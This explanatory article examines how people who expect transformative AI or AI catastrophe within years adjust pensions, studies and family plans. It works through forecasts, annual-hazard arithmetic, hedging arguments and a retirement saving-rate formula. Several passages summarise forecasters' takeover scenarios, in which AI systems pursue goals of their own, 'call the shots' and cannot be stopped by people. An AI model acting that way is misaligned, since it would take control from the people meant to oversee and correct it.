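# Life decisions made in the belief that transformative AI or catastrophe is near

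## Who plans their life around AI forecasts, and what they expect

Some people expect artificial intelligence to transform or end human life within a few years, and have changed how they save, study, work and raise a family. Nate Soares, president of a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as its makers intend, no longer pays into a pension. One student left university without a degree, and one parent stopped at a single child. If the forecasts are wrong, some of these decisions will be harder to reverse than others. A saver can make up missed contributions later, with some loss, but a couple who put off having a child at thirty-five often cannot have one at forty-five.

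Most of the people journalists have described making such choices work in AI research or have close ties to it. Outsiders, and sometimes insiders, use three terms from their shared vocabulary loosely.

### Transformative AI, timelines and p(doom)

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy and daily life at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how the next few years might go, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution had. The term covers both good and bad outcomes. It refers to AI's effects, whereas most published forecasts are about its abilities, such as the year in which AI can do the work of the best human researchers. Effects on jobs, prices and pensions might follow within months of that point or take many years.

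A *timeline* is a person's set of probabilities for when transformative AI will arrive, spread over many years, though people tend to quote it as one date. A *short* timeline puts the arrival within about ten years. The title of *AI 2027* misled enough readers that its writers added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published, and that their medians (the years by which they gave even odds of arrival) were somewhat later. Anyone who read the title as a date was therefore planning for something the writers thought less likely than not to happen by then.

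*p(doom)* is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The Public's Radio described it as half-joking slang, and its meaning varies. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people who quote a figure mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Elon Musk has put his at around 20% and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, but a 30-year-old cannot work out the chance of reaching 65 from either figure unless it comes with a date.

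### Two premises that call for different choices

People who say they have short timelines may mean that AI will soon change everything (the transformation premise) or that AI will probably kill us (the extinction premise). Anyone who expects extinction in the coming decade more or less has to expect transformation too, since an AI able to kill everyone could presumably also remake the economy. But someone can expect transformation without expecting extinction. Soares distinguishes the two. "I am not really an AI job apocalypse guy," he told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*. "I'm an AI kills all humans guy."

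Different forecasts about AI can justify opposite decisions about saving. If AI kills everyone by 2036, a 30-year-old will never spend money put aside for 2060, so it makes sense to spend it now or give it to people who might prevent the disaster. If AI instead takes over most paid work, wages may fall while the owners of companies and land do well, so the same 30-year-old has a reason to save more, and sooner, while still earning a salary. Annapurna (2026) asked users of LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* One commenter replied that if the world is heading towards a "permanent underclass", those who see it coming should try to stay out of it, which is no reason to save less. Another had become more careful with money because they expected strange times.

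Two people can both neglect a pension because of AI forecasts while expecting nearly opposite futures. Musk has also questioned retirement saving, but his forecast differs fundamentally from Soares's, as InternetUA's *Усі загинуть* (2026) noted. Jonathan Liu, who founded a company whose AI agent swiped through a dating app on its users' behalf, told The Public's Radio that he hoped superintelligence would bring "a utopia where nobody has to actually work ever again", which would make savings unnecessary. He added that superhuman AI could kill off humanity, so a single person may be weighing both outcomes.

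Other decisions also depend on which outcome a person expects. A student who expects AI to take over a profession has a reason to avoid training for it, and perhaps to study something else, while a student who expects extinction cares much less about the subject than about the years spent studying. Parents who expect transformation wonder what to teach a child, and those who expect extinction face the harder question of whether the child will grow up.

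Few people are certain that either transformative AI or catastrophe is near, so they have to plan for several possible outcomes. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years and a 50% chance that it transforms the economy by then without doing so. That leaves a 40% chance that careers, prices and retirement go on working much as they do now, and a life planned entirely around extinction would suit only the 10% case.

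### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

Five people or groups put their expectations on record between September and November 2026, and together they give a fair idea of the range. In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported a figure from Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported the figure Soares gave on Thompson's podcast. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, opened a lecture series in Toronto with a warning, transcribed in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he gave numbers, which were reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Futures Project, the forecasting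 group behind *AI 2027*, revised its estimates on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that the wait will be longer in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

| Who and when | Event | Window | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
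| Hubinger, September | Human extinction | Next decade | "over 10%" |
| Soares, October | Humanity gone | Next decade | "More than 50% that we don't have a decade" |
| Christiano, 9 November | AI takeover | Three years | "a high risk" |
| Christiano, 16 November | AI takeover | One year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | During 2027 | "will likely arrive", barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
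| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Erdil, 27 November | An intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Around 20% |
| Erdil, 27 November | Full automation of work | By 2040 | Even odds (his median) |

Only Hubinger's and Soares's forecasts were of deaths. Christiano's was of a takeover, by which he meant that AI systems would pursue goals of their own and "call the shots", and that a person would be no more able to stop them than to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process, which falls short of extinction. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gave a figure for his "high risk", near 50% within three years if the AI companies take no proactive steps.

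Patel, who hosted the November discussion, conflated the two premises when he introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI is likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo corrected him: "I don't think that we will probably all be dead in a couple years." He expects that, unless the companies slow down substantially, humans will probably lose control and AIs with the wrong goals will be running things.

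Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mostly about how much AI could speed up its own development if the supply of computing power and real-world data stayed roughly fixed. Better AI systems might use that supply so much more efficiently that they speed up AI research, which would produce still better systems, and so on. If this loop ran through many orders of magnitude of improvement before stopping, ten years of progress might arrive in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They agreed that the gap is not huge and that even Erdil's estimate is high enough to justify having a plan.

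The November revision by Lifland and colleagues relies mainly on one estimate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their own model-based forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They then extrapolated by several methods, which gave central estimates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for when AI would replace human researchers. They published in a hurry and said the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. The input may be a greater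 concern, since it is a single uncertain estimate for a single company.

Such forecasts also change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The group noted there that it had promised to update in both directions. Its dates moved earlier again in November and may still move later, which matters to anyone making an irreversible decision in 2026.

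### Who disputes the numbers

Some of the sharpest criticism questions whether anyone can estimate the probability of extinction at all, since there are no past cases to count. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has himself suggested 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, also calls any number a wild guess, and adds that AI doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios noted that inside a lab a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas passengers who heard the same figure before take-off would get off the plane. But a guess may be too low as easily as too high, and a person deciding about a pension this year still has to assume some probability, even if only implicitly.

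Others accept forecasting but doubt that AI will advance so quickly. Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarised Ramez Naam's argument, made on Smith's blog in September, that no such explosion is imminent. Smith himself had grown sceptical that the explosion was the right thing to argue about. A reader named Jim, quoted in Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), uses AI at work all day and objected that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, conceded that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness, but his forecast is about whether that will last. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out that ordinary use is also a poor guide to unreleased models, because lab employees work with new systems weeks before the public does.

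Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public when Hubinger published his post, and many people took it for fear marketing or a blunder. Fear marketing is a weak explanation of the forecasts in general, because prominent researchers had been giving similar figures for years.

### How the choices became news, and how little anyone knows about them

In March 2026, public discussion of AI catastrophe had quietened enough for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy to release a podcast called *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which presented Soares as one of those who had not moved on. Attention returned on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that drew more than 110 million views on X. Hubinger wrote in support that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Fortune (2026) called Coxon's warning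 the first about AI to go truly mainstream, and senators of both parties responded within two days. By the end of the month, *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas 2026) was describing a mother, Molly Kinder, who read the warnings on her phone while walking home from her children's school and stopped abruptly in the street.

In October, attention moved from the forecasts to the lives of the forecasters. Gioino's article about Soares's pension appeared on the 27th, and within two days other outlets ran versions of it, some in other languages. Some retellings left out the uncertainty. Wilkins (2026), *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, had a headline that also described Soares as "So Sure We're All Going to Die", although he had said "more than 50%" and, in the same interview, that he did not think the outcome was inevitable.

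This is thin evidence of how people in general behave, because much of it comes from interviews with a small circle of people around San Francisco. On 17 October the Chinese site Huxiu ran *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), a republication of interviews that Rob Price had conducted for *Business Insider*. It includes Kokotajlo, who has less money each year than the year before, and an AI researcher under the pseudonym Henry, who gives a third of his income to AI safety groups and has sworn off dating. The Chinese editor had first shared the piece nearly two years earlier, so these people made their choices on forecasts from well before the revisions of 2026. Reporters also look for striking cases, so they are less likely to write about someone who gives AI a 30% chance of ending the world and still pays into a pension. Nobody knows how many such people there are.

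Surveys reach far more people, but they mostly measure feelings, and a worried person may not have changed any plans. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of American adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals who were worried rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed (45% to 44%). Prior's *One In Seven American Parents Has Already Slashed College Savings* (2026) gives one of the few figures on behaviour. Those parents acted out of fear for jobs, so the figure is evidence about people who expect AI to be transformative rather than catastrophic, and it covers only one kind of saving in one country.

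Forum threads show people's reasoning, which polls lack, but they draw far fewer responses. In a post on 18 November, Annapurna asked whether anyone on LessWrong had stopped saving, cut back on work or started on a list of things to do before superintelligence arrives. The post drew two replies in its first hours, both from people who had not.

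## Turning a forecast into odds, and allowing for error

Besides a forecast, a person deciding about a pension needs to know when it will pay out and how likely each kind of future is by then. The Irish Times column *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) correctly notes that the figure in its title leaves odds of almost 90% that humans will still exist. But a 30-year-old would start drawing a pension closer to 2061, so a forecast for the next four years covers only the start of the wait.

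### The date a decision depends on

In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) estimates that a new book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the planning, the publisher's delays and the time it needs to find readers. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord used to think there was no time left for another book, and now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. The same forecast reduces the value of a pension much more, because the pension is 35 years away.

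Forecasters usually publish a median or the probability for a single window, so readers often have to estimate the probability for the year they need. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, described how analysts do this for a large survey of AI researchers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. A reader with only one figure has to infer the whole curve from it. The simplest way is to assume that the event has the same chance of happening each year, provided it has not happened already.

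### Annual hazard

The *annual hazard* is the chance that the expected event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard is a constant h, the chance of getting through n years without the event is (1 − h)ⁿ. That chance falls to one half at the median, m years away, so h = 1 − 2^(−1/m). For medians more than a few years away, h is very close to 0.69 ÷ m, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. A median of ten years therefore means a hazard of about 7% a year. This approximation overstates the hazard for very short timelines, giving 35% for a median of two years when the exact formula gives 29%.

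Soares told Gioino's readers that the odds are better than even that humanity does not have ten years left. That implies a risk of at least 6.7% a year. If that rate held until 2061, the chance of anyone being alive to draw a pension would be under 9%. Hubinger's "over 10%" for the next decade implies a risk of about 1% a year and about a 69% chance of reaching 2061. The 10% in the Irish Times headline covers only about four years, which implies a risk of 2.6% a year and about a 40% chance of reaching 2061.

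Soares and Hubinger made no forecast for 2061, and it is probably wrong to carry their rates forward that far. Christiano's warning is the clearest example. He puts the chance of an AI takeover within a year nearer 10% than 1%, and Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that he thinks a takeover is possible within six to twelve months. If the hazard stayed at 10% a year for 35 years, the chance that people would still be in charge would be 2.5%. But the danger he describes comes with a particular event, the arrival of AI systems able to take over, and if people get through that safely, the hazard afterwards may be far lower. It is better to apply a yearly hazard to the arrival of transformative AI and estimate the chance of catastrophe separately.

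The hazard of arrival is unlikely to stay constant. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* illustrates a model by Tom Davidson that treats each calendar year as one trial at building human-level AI, with the same chance of success every year. The chance is unknown, and each year without success is a reason to think it is lower. Suppose someone considers 2% and 20% a year equally plausible. Their hazard for the coming year is the average, 11%. After ten years without success, the 20% value looks much less plausible, and their hazard falls to about 4%.

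Kokotajlo's odds from early 2026 imply an annual hazard that rises and then falls. As Ord split them by American presidential term, they were 28% for the current term, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after, with 24% left for later. That is a hazard of about 11% a year until January 2029, then 15%, then 10%. His median was 2030, four years away. A constant hazard with that median would leave only about a 1% chance of waiting more than 25 years, whereas Kokotajlo gave this 10%. He has since brought his dates forward, but a constant hazard is still a fair guide only up to the median. Well beyond it, where a 30-year-old's retirement lies, it understates the chance of still waiting.

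### The odds of a 30-year-old

A hypothetical 30-year-old in late 2026 plans to retire at 65 and sees a 90% chance that transformative AI arrives before then. If the hazard is constant, the chance of arrival is about 6.4% a year and the median arrival date is around 2037, close to Ord's median of 2038. This person also sees a 25% chance that transformative AI, if it comes, will bring catastrophe.

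That 25% is the chance of catastrophe *given* arrival. People who quote a p(doom) have usually already allowed for the chance that AI never gets that far, and many give no date. In 2023 AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey that Adamczewski analysed, tried to fix the missing date by adding "within the next 100 years" to the extinction question for some participants. Someone who starts from an overall figure with a date, say 22.5% by 2061, has to divide it by the 90% chance of arrival to get back to the 25%. Multiplying by 90% again would count the doubt about arrival twice.

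The probability of catastrophe is then 90% × 25% = 22.5%, and the probability of survival in a changed world is 90% × 75% = 67.5%. The remaining 10% is the probability of an ordinary world, in which careers, prices and retirement work much as they do now until 2061.

A decision that pays off sooner is much more likely to do so while the world is still ordinary. The table gives the same person's odds for four horizons, assuming that the hazard is constant and that any catastrophe comes soon after transformative AI arrives. It leaves out ordinary causes of death.

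| Years ahead | A decision on that scale | Catastrophe | Survival in a changed world | Ordinary world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Writing a book | 7% | 21% | 72% |
| 10 | Changing profession | 12% | 36% | 52% |
| 20 | Raising a child | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| 35 | Saving for retirement | 22.5% | 67.5% | 10% |

A person who expects AI to transform the world before they retire should still expect the next five years to be mostly normal.

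People disagree about how much probability to give an ordinary future. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, an essay now some years old, Mowshowitz gave two ways in which life might stay recognisable. Developers might run out of training data, so that AI peaks not far above the systems of the time, or regulation and other barriers might keep AI out of much of the economy. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy thought such a future perhaps still plausible but less likely than it had seemed. Economic figures give it more support. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI had not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, although it had beaten nearly every forecast of its abilities.

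Savings need one more step because money would be useless in some changed worlds, perhaps because everyone has plenty or because whoever is in control no longer honours old claims. If that happens in a third of them, the 30-year-old can use savings in the ordinary world (10%) and in two thirds of the changed worlds (45%), so the *usable-savings probability*, q, is 55%. The other 45% is split equally between catastrophe and changed worlds where money is useless. People argue a lot about the 25% figure for catastrophe, but the guess about money lowers q just as much, and there is hardly any evidence for it.

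Changing one assumption at a time shows how far q depends on each.

| Assumption changed | Catastrophe | Changed world | Ordinary world | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 67.5% | 10% | 55% |
| Chance of arrival by 2061 is 74% | 18.5% | 55.5% | 26% | 63% |
| Chance of catastrophe given arrival is 5% | 4.5% | 85.5% | 10% | 67% |
| Money is useless in two thirds of changed worlds | 22.5% | 67.5% | 10% | 32.5% |

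The 74% comes from Ord's forecast. His range extends to 100 years, with a 10% chance of a longer wait. A lognormal curve through that point and his median gives about 74% by 2061. The 5% is loosely based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which asked experts for the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert put this at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the 2030 figure rises to 1%, and the Institute describes the overall increase as roughly fivefold.

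### Why plan for an outcome that looks unlikely

On these odds, the ordinary world is the least likely outcome for the 30-year-old's retirement, so why should anyone prepare for it? A *hedge* is a choice that leaves a person somewhat worse off if the forecast is right and protects them if it is wrong. The argument for hedging has four premises, some better supported than others.

A choice matters only in the futures where it has effects. A pension contribution does nothing for someone who dies before 65, so only the futures in which they live longer can justify it. Ustice, one of the two people who answered Annapurna's question about retirement saving, made this point with a deliberately extreme number. Someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs "a plan for the other 20%", because in that case a whole life lies ahead. This is true, but the 80% still matters. Money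 spent today gives pleasure in every future, while savings pay off only in that 20%, so they have to do five times as much good there to break even. In general, a hedge that costs c is worth having if p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance of the future it guards against and L is the loss it prevents. If q, the chance that the savings pay off, is 55%, a dollar has to do about 1.8 times as much good in retirement as it would now. This condition leads to the formula for how much to save.

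Another premise, which Mowshowitz stressed, is that some losses are permanent. Moving pleasures forward and running up debts can help a little, but the returns shrink quickly, and even the most extreme timelines he had seen were long enough for the debts to come due. People who are unprepared for a normal future also suffer before it comes, because they are under stress and find it harder to admit a mistake. But catastrophe would cause permanent losses as well. Somebody who puts off seeing a distant parent or writing a novel until retirement is betting that the world will stay normal, so the same reasoning supports doing a few such things early. Stanislav Krym, Annapurna's other respondent, added the useful caveat that rushing through a list of lifetime ambitions makes sense only if superintelligence would take one of the opportunities away.

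The poor record of doomsday forecasts is weaker evidence against new ones than it looks. Many have failed, from Harold Camping's Judgment Day of 2011 to the catastrophe expected by staff at the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy. Mowshowitz says the RAND staff famously did not pay into their retirement accounts, but adds that they were perhaps not so crazy, given the close calls of the Cold War. Their odds may have been reasonable even though no catastrophe came. The record is also skewed, because nobody would be around to write down a forecast of extinction that came true. Still, the failures show how readily people come to believe such things, including clever people who spend all day on the subject.

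Todd scored predictions of AI's abilities against eighteen months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected AI to move more slowly than it did. Professional-grade forecasters with excellent records on world politics did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. By Todd's account AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. This is good evidence for the 30-year-old's 90%. It is little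 help in judging the 25%, because nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of what powerful AI does after it arrives.

The last premise is that people should combine their own estimate with those of informed people who disagree. Ord argues that anyone with a narrow range of dates must think their peers very unlikely to see more clearly than they do, "when that actually happens half the time". The dissenters on AI are hard to dismiss. Naam (2026) argued the sceptical side in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, and Noah Smith, whose blog published it, credits him with predicting the growth of solar power and batteries long before most people understood it. The premise also applies to sceptics. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, pointed out that believers in imminent superintelligence include pioneers of AI and people with impressive forecasting records,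 so a person who gives it a 1% chance should raise their estimate.

Mixing two forecasts means averaging the probabilities of each outcome rather than the median years, because an average of two medians hides the long tails. Suppose the 30-year-old gives half the weight to the forecast of an informed friend, who puts the chance of arrival by 2061 at 60% and the chance of catastrophe given arrival at 5%. The friend's odds are 3% catastrophe, 57% changed world and 40% ordinary world. The mixture is about 13%, 62% and 25%, which raises q from 55% to about two thirds.

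The number of people who believe a forecast can be misleading if they did not form their views independently. Ten friends who live together, use the same forum and agree on a forecast may provide only as much evidence as one or two independent opinions. Mowshowitz saw an earlier wave of people upend their lives over predictions that he thought made little physical sense, and he attributed this largely to people adopting the beliefs of those around them.

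Some people go further and divide the probability of any detailed story about the future by a fixed factor, such as five, because such stories tend to fail at some point nobody foresaw. Someone who starts from a 10% chance that AI kills everyone this century ends up at 2%. That is close to the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash, a risk most people handle by wearing a seat belt, and it would not be a reason to change much about a life. But this argument depends on the final probability being small. Someone who still believes in a 20% chance after the cut has no reason to be reassured by the comparison with car crashes, and needs the other premises.

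### What an emergency justifies

People who accept all this may still feel that AI is an emergency and that ordinary prudence doesn't apply. Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, argues that the right response depends partly on how long the emergency lasts. Someone facing a five-hour crisis may do well to skip sleep, leave the cleaning and call in favours. If the crisis lasts a year, the same person will get more done by sleeping normally, and the longer it lasts, the more their life should look like anyone else's.

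The rest of her answer depends on whether the person knows what to do. Working absurd hours at a dull job makes sense for someone who will certainly lose their home without the money, because they know exactly what the sacrifice will achieve. Salamon thinks nobody knows as accurately what would help with AI. She would not have been very surprised if the period of greatest risk came within a couple of years or after more than thirty. She also suspected that many people burning themselves out on one plan would have helped as much, even over five years, by building general abilities. She therefore favours friendships, serious hobbies, scientific and engineering skill, and practice at finishing things with other people.

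Salamon allows that alarm can do some good as a wake-up call. If people respond by exercising, studying and facing awkward conversations, it has probably helped. If they live on stimulants and say they have no time for textbooks, they are harming a future they may turn out to have. She also opposes setting aside hopes for romance or children because of AI, which she calls probably the hardest of her opinions to justify. Her evidence is what she has seen around her, and much of her case concerns people who are trying to prevent a catastrophe. People who expect one but aren't working to prevent it have even less to gain from losing sleep.

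### Objections to hedging

A hedge should depend on the odds. The 30-year-old with q at 55% should plan differently from a colleague with q at 95%, and differently again if q falls to 20%. One complaint about hedging is that people who hedge against everything end up living exactly as they would have without a forecast. This is true of people who use uncertainty as an excuse. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before, because no eruption is also a credible outcome. The complaint has more force for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to leave university or have a child, than for choices that can be adjusted by degree, such as how much to put into a pension.

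Another objection is that the bad record of doomsayers cannot outweigh strong specific evidence. In principle this is right. If someone gives a forecast of transformation a 2% chance based only on that record, then sees evidence ten times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false, they should move to about 17%. To reach 90%, they would need evidence about 440 times as likely. Believers think the run of results in 2026, together with METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, comes close to that. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) describes estimating earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, then three months later estimating that it would arrive by 2030.

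A change that fast can mean that the evidence is strong or that the earlier view had little support, and probably both are true here. The evidence is about how soon AI will be able to do things. It can change the 30-year-old's 90%, but it doesn't settle what happens to people and money afterwards, which mostly determines q. A reader of *You will be OK*, an essay meant to comfort people frightened by AI, argued that an outcome being more than 50% likely is no reason to ignore the less likely ones. That applies whether someone sees a 75% chance of being fine or an 80% chance of being dead.

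The objection with the highest stakes is that hedging takes time away from preventing the disaster. In the discussion of Ord's essay, one commenter put the chance of fully automated AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. The commenter argued that most people working on the problem should concentrate on those early dates, because their efforts would count for more if AI came early and because work aimed at an early arrival tends to stay useful if AI comes late, more so than the reverse. Ord agrees that AI may come early, and wants governments and academics to prepare harder for that. But he guesses that if someone's best project would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best project about half the time after allowing for AI.

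Neither of them was discussing pensions. Most private hedges take only a little extra money or attention, and a standing payment into a retirement account takes no time once it is set up. The objection does apply to choices that fill years, such as doing a doctorate or raising children, and to people whose work might alter the outcome. Mowshowitz, asked about children, said he could think of only a very small number of people for whom working on AI risk might change his advice to have children, and told his readers they were not among them.

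### Undoing a choice, and when to look again

When a choice can't be made in part, picking an option that is easy to reverse can give much of the protection that hedging gives elsewhere. A student can take a leave of absence instead of withdrawing, which may mean having to apply again to return. A worker who asks for a four-day week can usually ask for the fifth day back later, which probably isn't possible after resigning and calling the profession pointless. Many irreversible choices have a reversible version with slightly greater drawbacks. On the 30-year-old's odds, the chance of transformative AI arriving in any one year is only about 6%, so spending a year on the reversible version seldom gives up much.

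A sensible rule is to make reversible choices on one's own best odds and correct them later. An irreversible choice should also look acceptable on the odds of the informed friend who disagrees. If the 30-year-old would be content with the choice whether the ordinary world has a 10% or a 40% chance, the two don't need to settle their disagreement first. If the choice is wise at 10% but ruinous at 40%, it would be better to find a version that is acceptable at both.

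Delaying a decision can be risky, because some opportunities are lost while people wait. Ord thinks the uncertainty about transformative AI is very unlikely to clear up until it is upon us. Someone who waits for the experts to agree before having children, for example, may in effect be deciding not to have them.

Anyone who acts on odds has to revisit them, and forecasters change theirs often. In the spring, the AI Futures Project said it tentatively planned to revise its forecasts every quarter. Rearranging one's life at every revision would be too disruptive. A better approach is to review the odds at a fixed time each year, such as the first week of January, and to choose two or three events that would prompt an earlier review.

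The events need to be easy to recognise. Ord's thresholds include AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress. A reader objected that people would argue for years about whether such thresholds had been met. Ord accepted that they were vague but kept them because they matter most for planning. A household might prefer an event it can check, such as the first year its profession hires no beginners.

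The experts' forecasts can also be checked at the end of 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence during that year, as Patel recorded after their November discussion. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game sold on Steam, a large online video game shop, and can control robots to do jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. If such robots exist by the end of the year and superintelligence does not, Erdil's forecast will have been more accurate.

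It is worth deciding beforehand how far to move in that case. Suppose Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI will outdo every human expert before 2029, Erdil gives 20%, and someone thinks the two men equally likely to be right. If January 2029 arrives without such AI, the weight on Kokotajlo's view should drop from 50% to about 38%, which is a real change but much smaller than press coverage would suggest. Ord expects many people to write off the whole subject once 2027 passes without incident, because they heard a scenario as a prediction. A commenter on *Enough about AI timelines* saw the same habit in planning, where people fix on a median year and forget the years on either side. Someone who writes the full spread of dates beside their plans can see one pass without concluding that they were wrong about everything, or that they must double the stakes on the next one.

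## How much to save for retirement

Some people who expect AI to end or remake the world have reduced or stopped their pension contributions because the payout is so far off.

### Who has stopped, and why

Nate Soares still has the 401(k), an American workplace pension account, that he opened as an engineer at Google, but he has added nothing to it for a decade. Headlines focused on that gap, which alone is weak evidence about whether he saves for retirement, because he left Google in 2014 and a worker can't pay into a former employer's plan. His statement "I do not save for retirement right now," which Gioino also quoted, is stronger evidence. He gave his odds in October 2026, after roughly ten years without contributions.

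Others save less without stopping entirely. At a party in London in the summer of 2022, an AI alignment researcher told another guest that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, although the government rewards higher payments. They all doubted they would need the money. The guest spent weeks wondering whether to do the same, and later told the story from memory on the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Several readers replied that they still paid into their pensions. One regretted every payment after Google released its Gemini 1.5 model in early 2024. That reader's median date for transformative AI had not moved much, but the very late dates on which a pension's value depends had come to look less likely.

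Elon Musk gives similar advice because he expects AI to make everyone well off. In January he told a podcast audience not to worry about putting money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because "it won't matter". *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he predicts AI will surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, robots will eventually outnumber people, and everyone will have an income that buys whatever they want. He also expects that within five years everyone, with or without savings, will have better medical care than anyone can get now.

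This argument requires both abundance and a way for everyone to get a share of it. Musk asserted that everyone would get a share without explaining who would provide it. He described himself as more optimistic than most, and nearly all financial professionals advise the opposite. He is also the richest man in the world, so he loses nothing if he is wrong about pensions. Many of his listeners have little to fall back on. A Federal Reserve survey cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez found that 55% of American adults had enough saved to cover three months of expenses, down from 59% in 2021, and that fewer than half could cover a $2,000 bill from savings.

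Both replies to Annapurna's question on LessWrong favoured saving. Krym was concerned about a possible permanent underclass, and Ustice expected strange times ahead. Ustice also hoped people would prevent the danger, as software engineers had done with the Y2K bug, which might otherwise have done real damage.

### Deriving a saving rate

How much less someone should save depends on q, the usable-savings probability, and on how much they would mind being poor in old age. Suppose, for example, that someone works for 40 years on a steady salary and then lives for 20 years without one, with no state pension and no interest on savings. If they save a share s of their salary each year, they can spend 1 − s of a year's salary in each working year and 2s in each year of retirement, because 40 years of saving cover 20 years of spending.

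Suppose the person moves one dollar from this year's spending into savings. They are certain to lose what the dollar would have bought, but they gain a dollar in old age only with probability q. The saving rate is right when the loss and the uncertain gain have the same value, because then saving more or less would not help.

A dollar is worth more to someone who has less to spend, and g measures how much more. If g is 1, halving a person's spending doubles the value to them of an extra dollar. If g is 2, halving it makes the extra dollar four times as valuable. In general, an extra dollar is worth 1/cᵍ to someone who spends c, so the best rate satisfies

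1/(1 − s)^g = q/(2s)^g

which rearranges to

2s/(1 − s) = q^(1/g)

The left side is now spending in retirement as a fraction of spending while at work. Solving for s gives

s = 0.5q^(1/g) / (1 + 0.5q^(1/g))

| q | Saving rate, g = 1 | Saving rate, g = 2 | Saving in proportion to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.55 | 22% | 27% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 18% | 7% |

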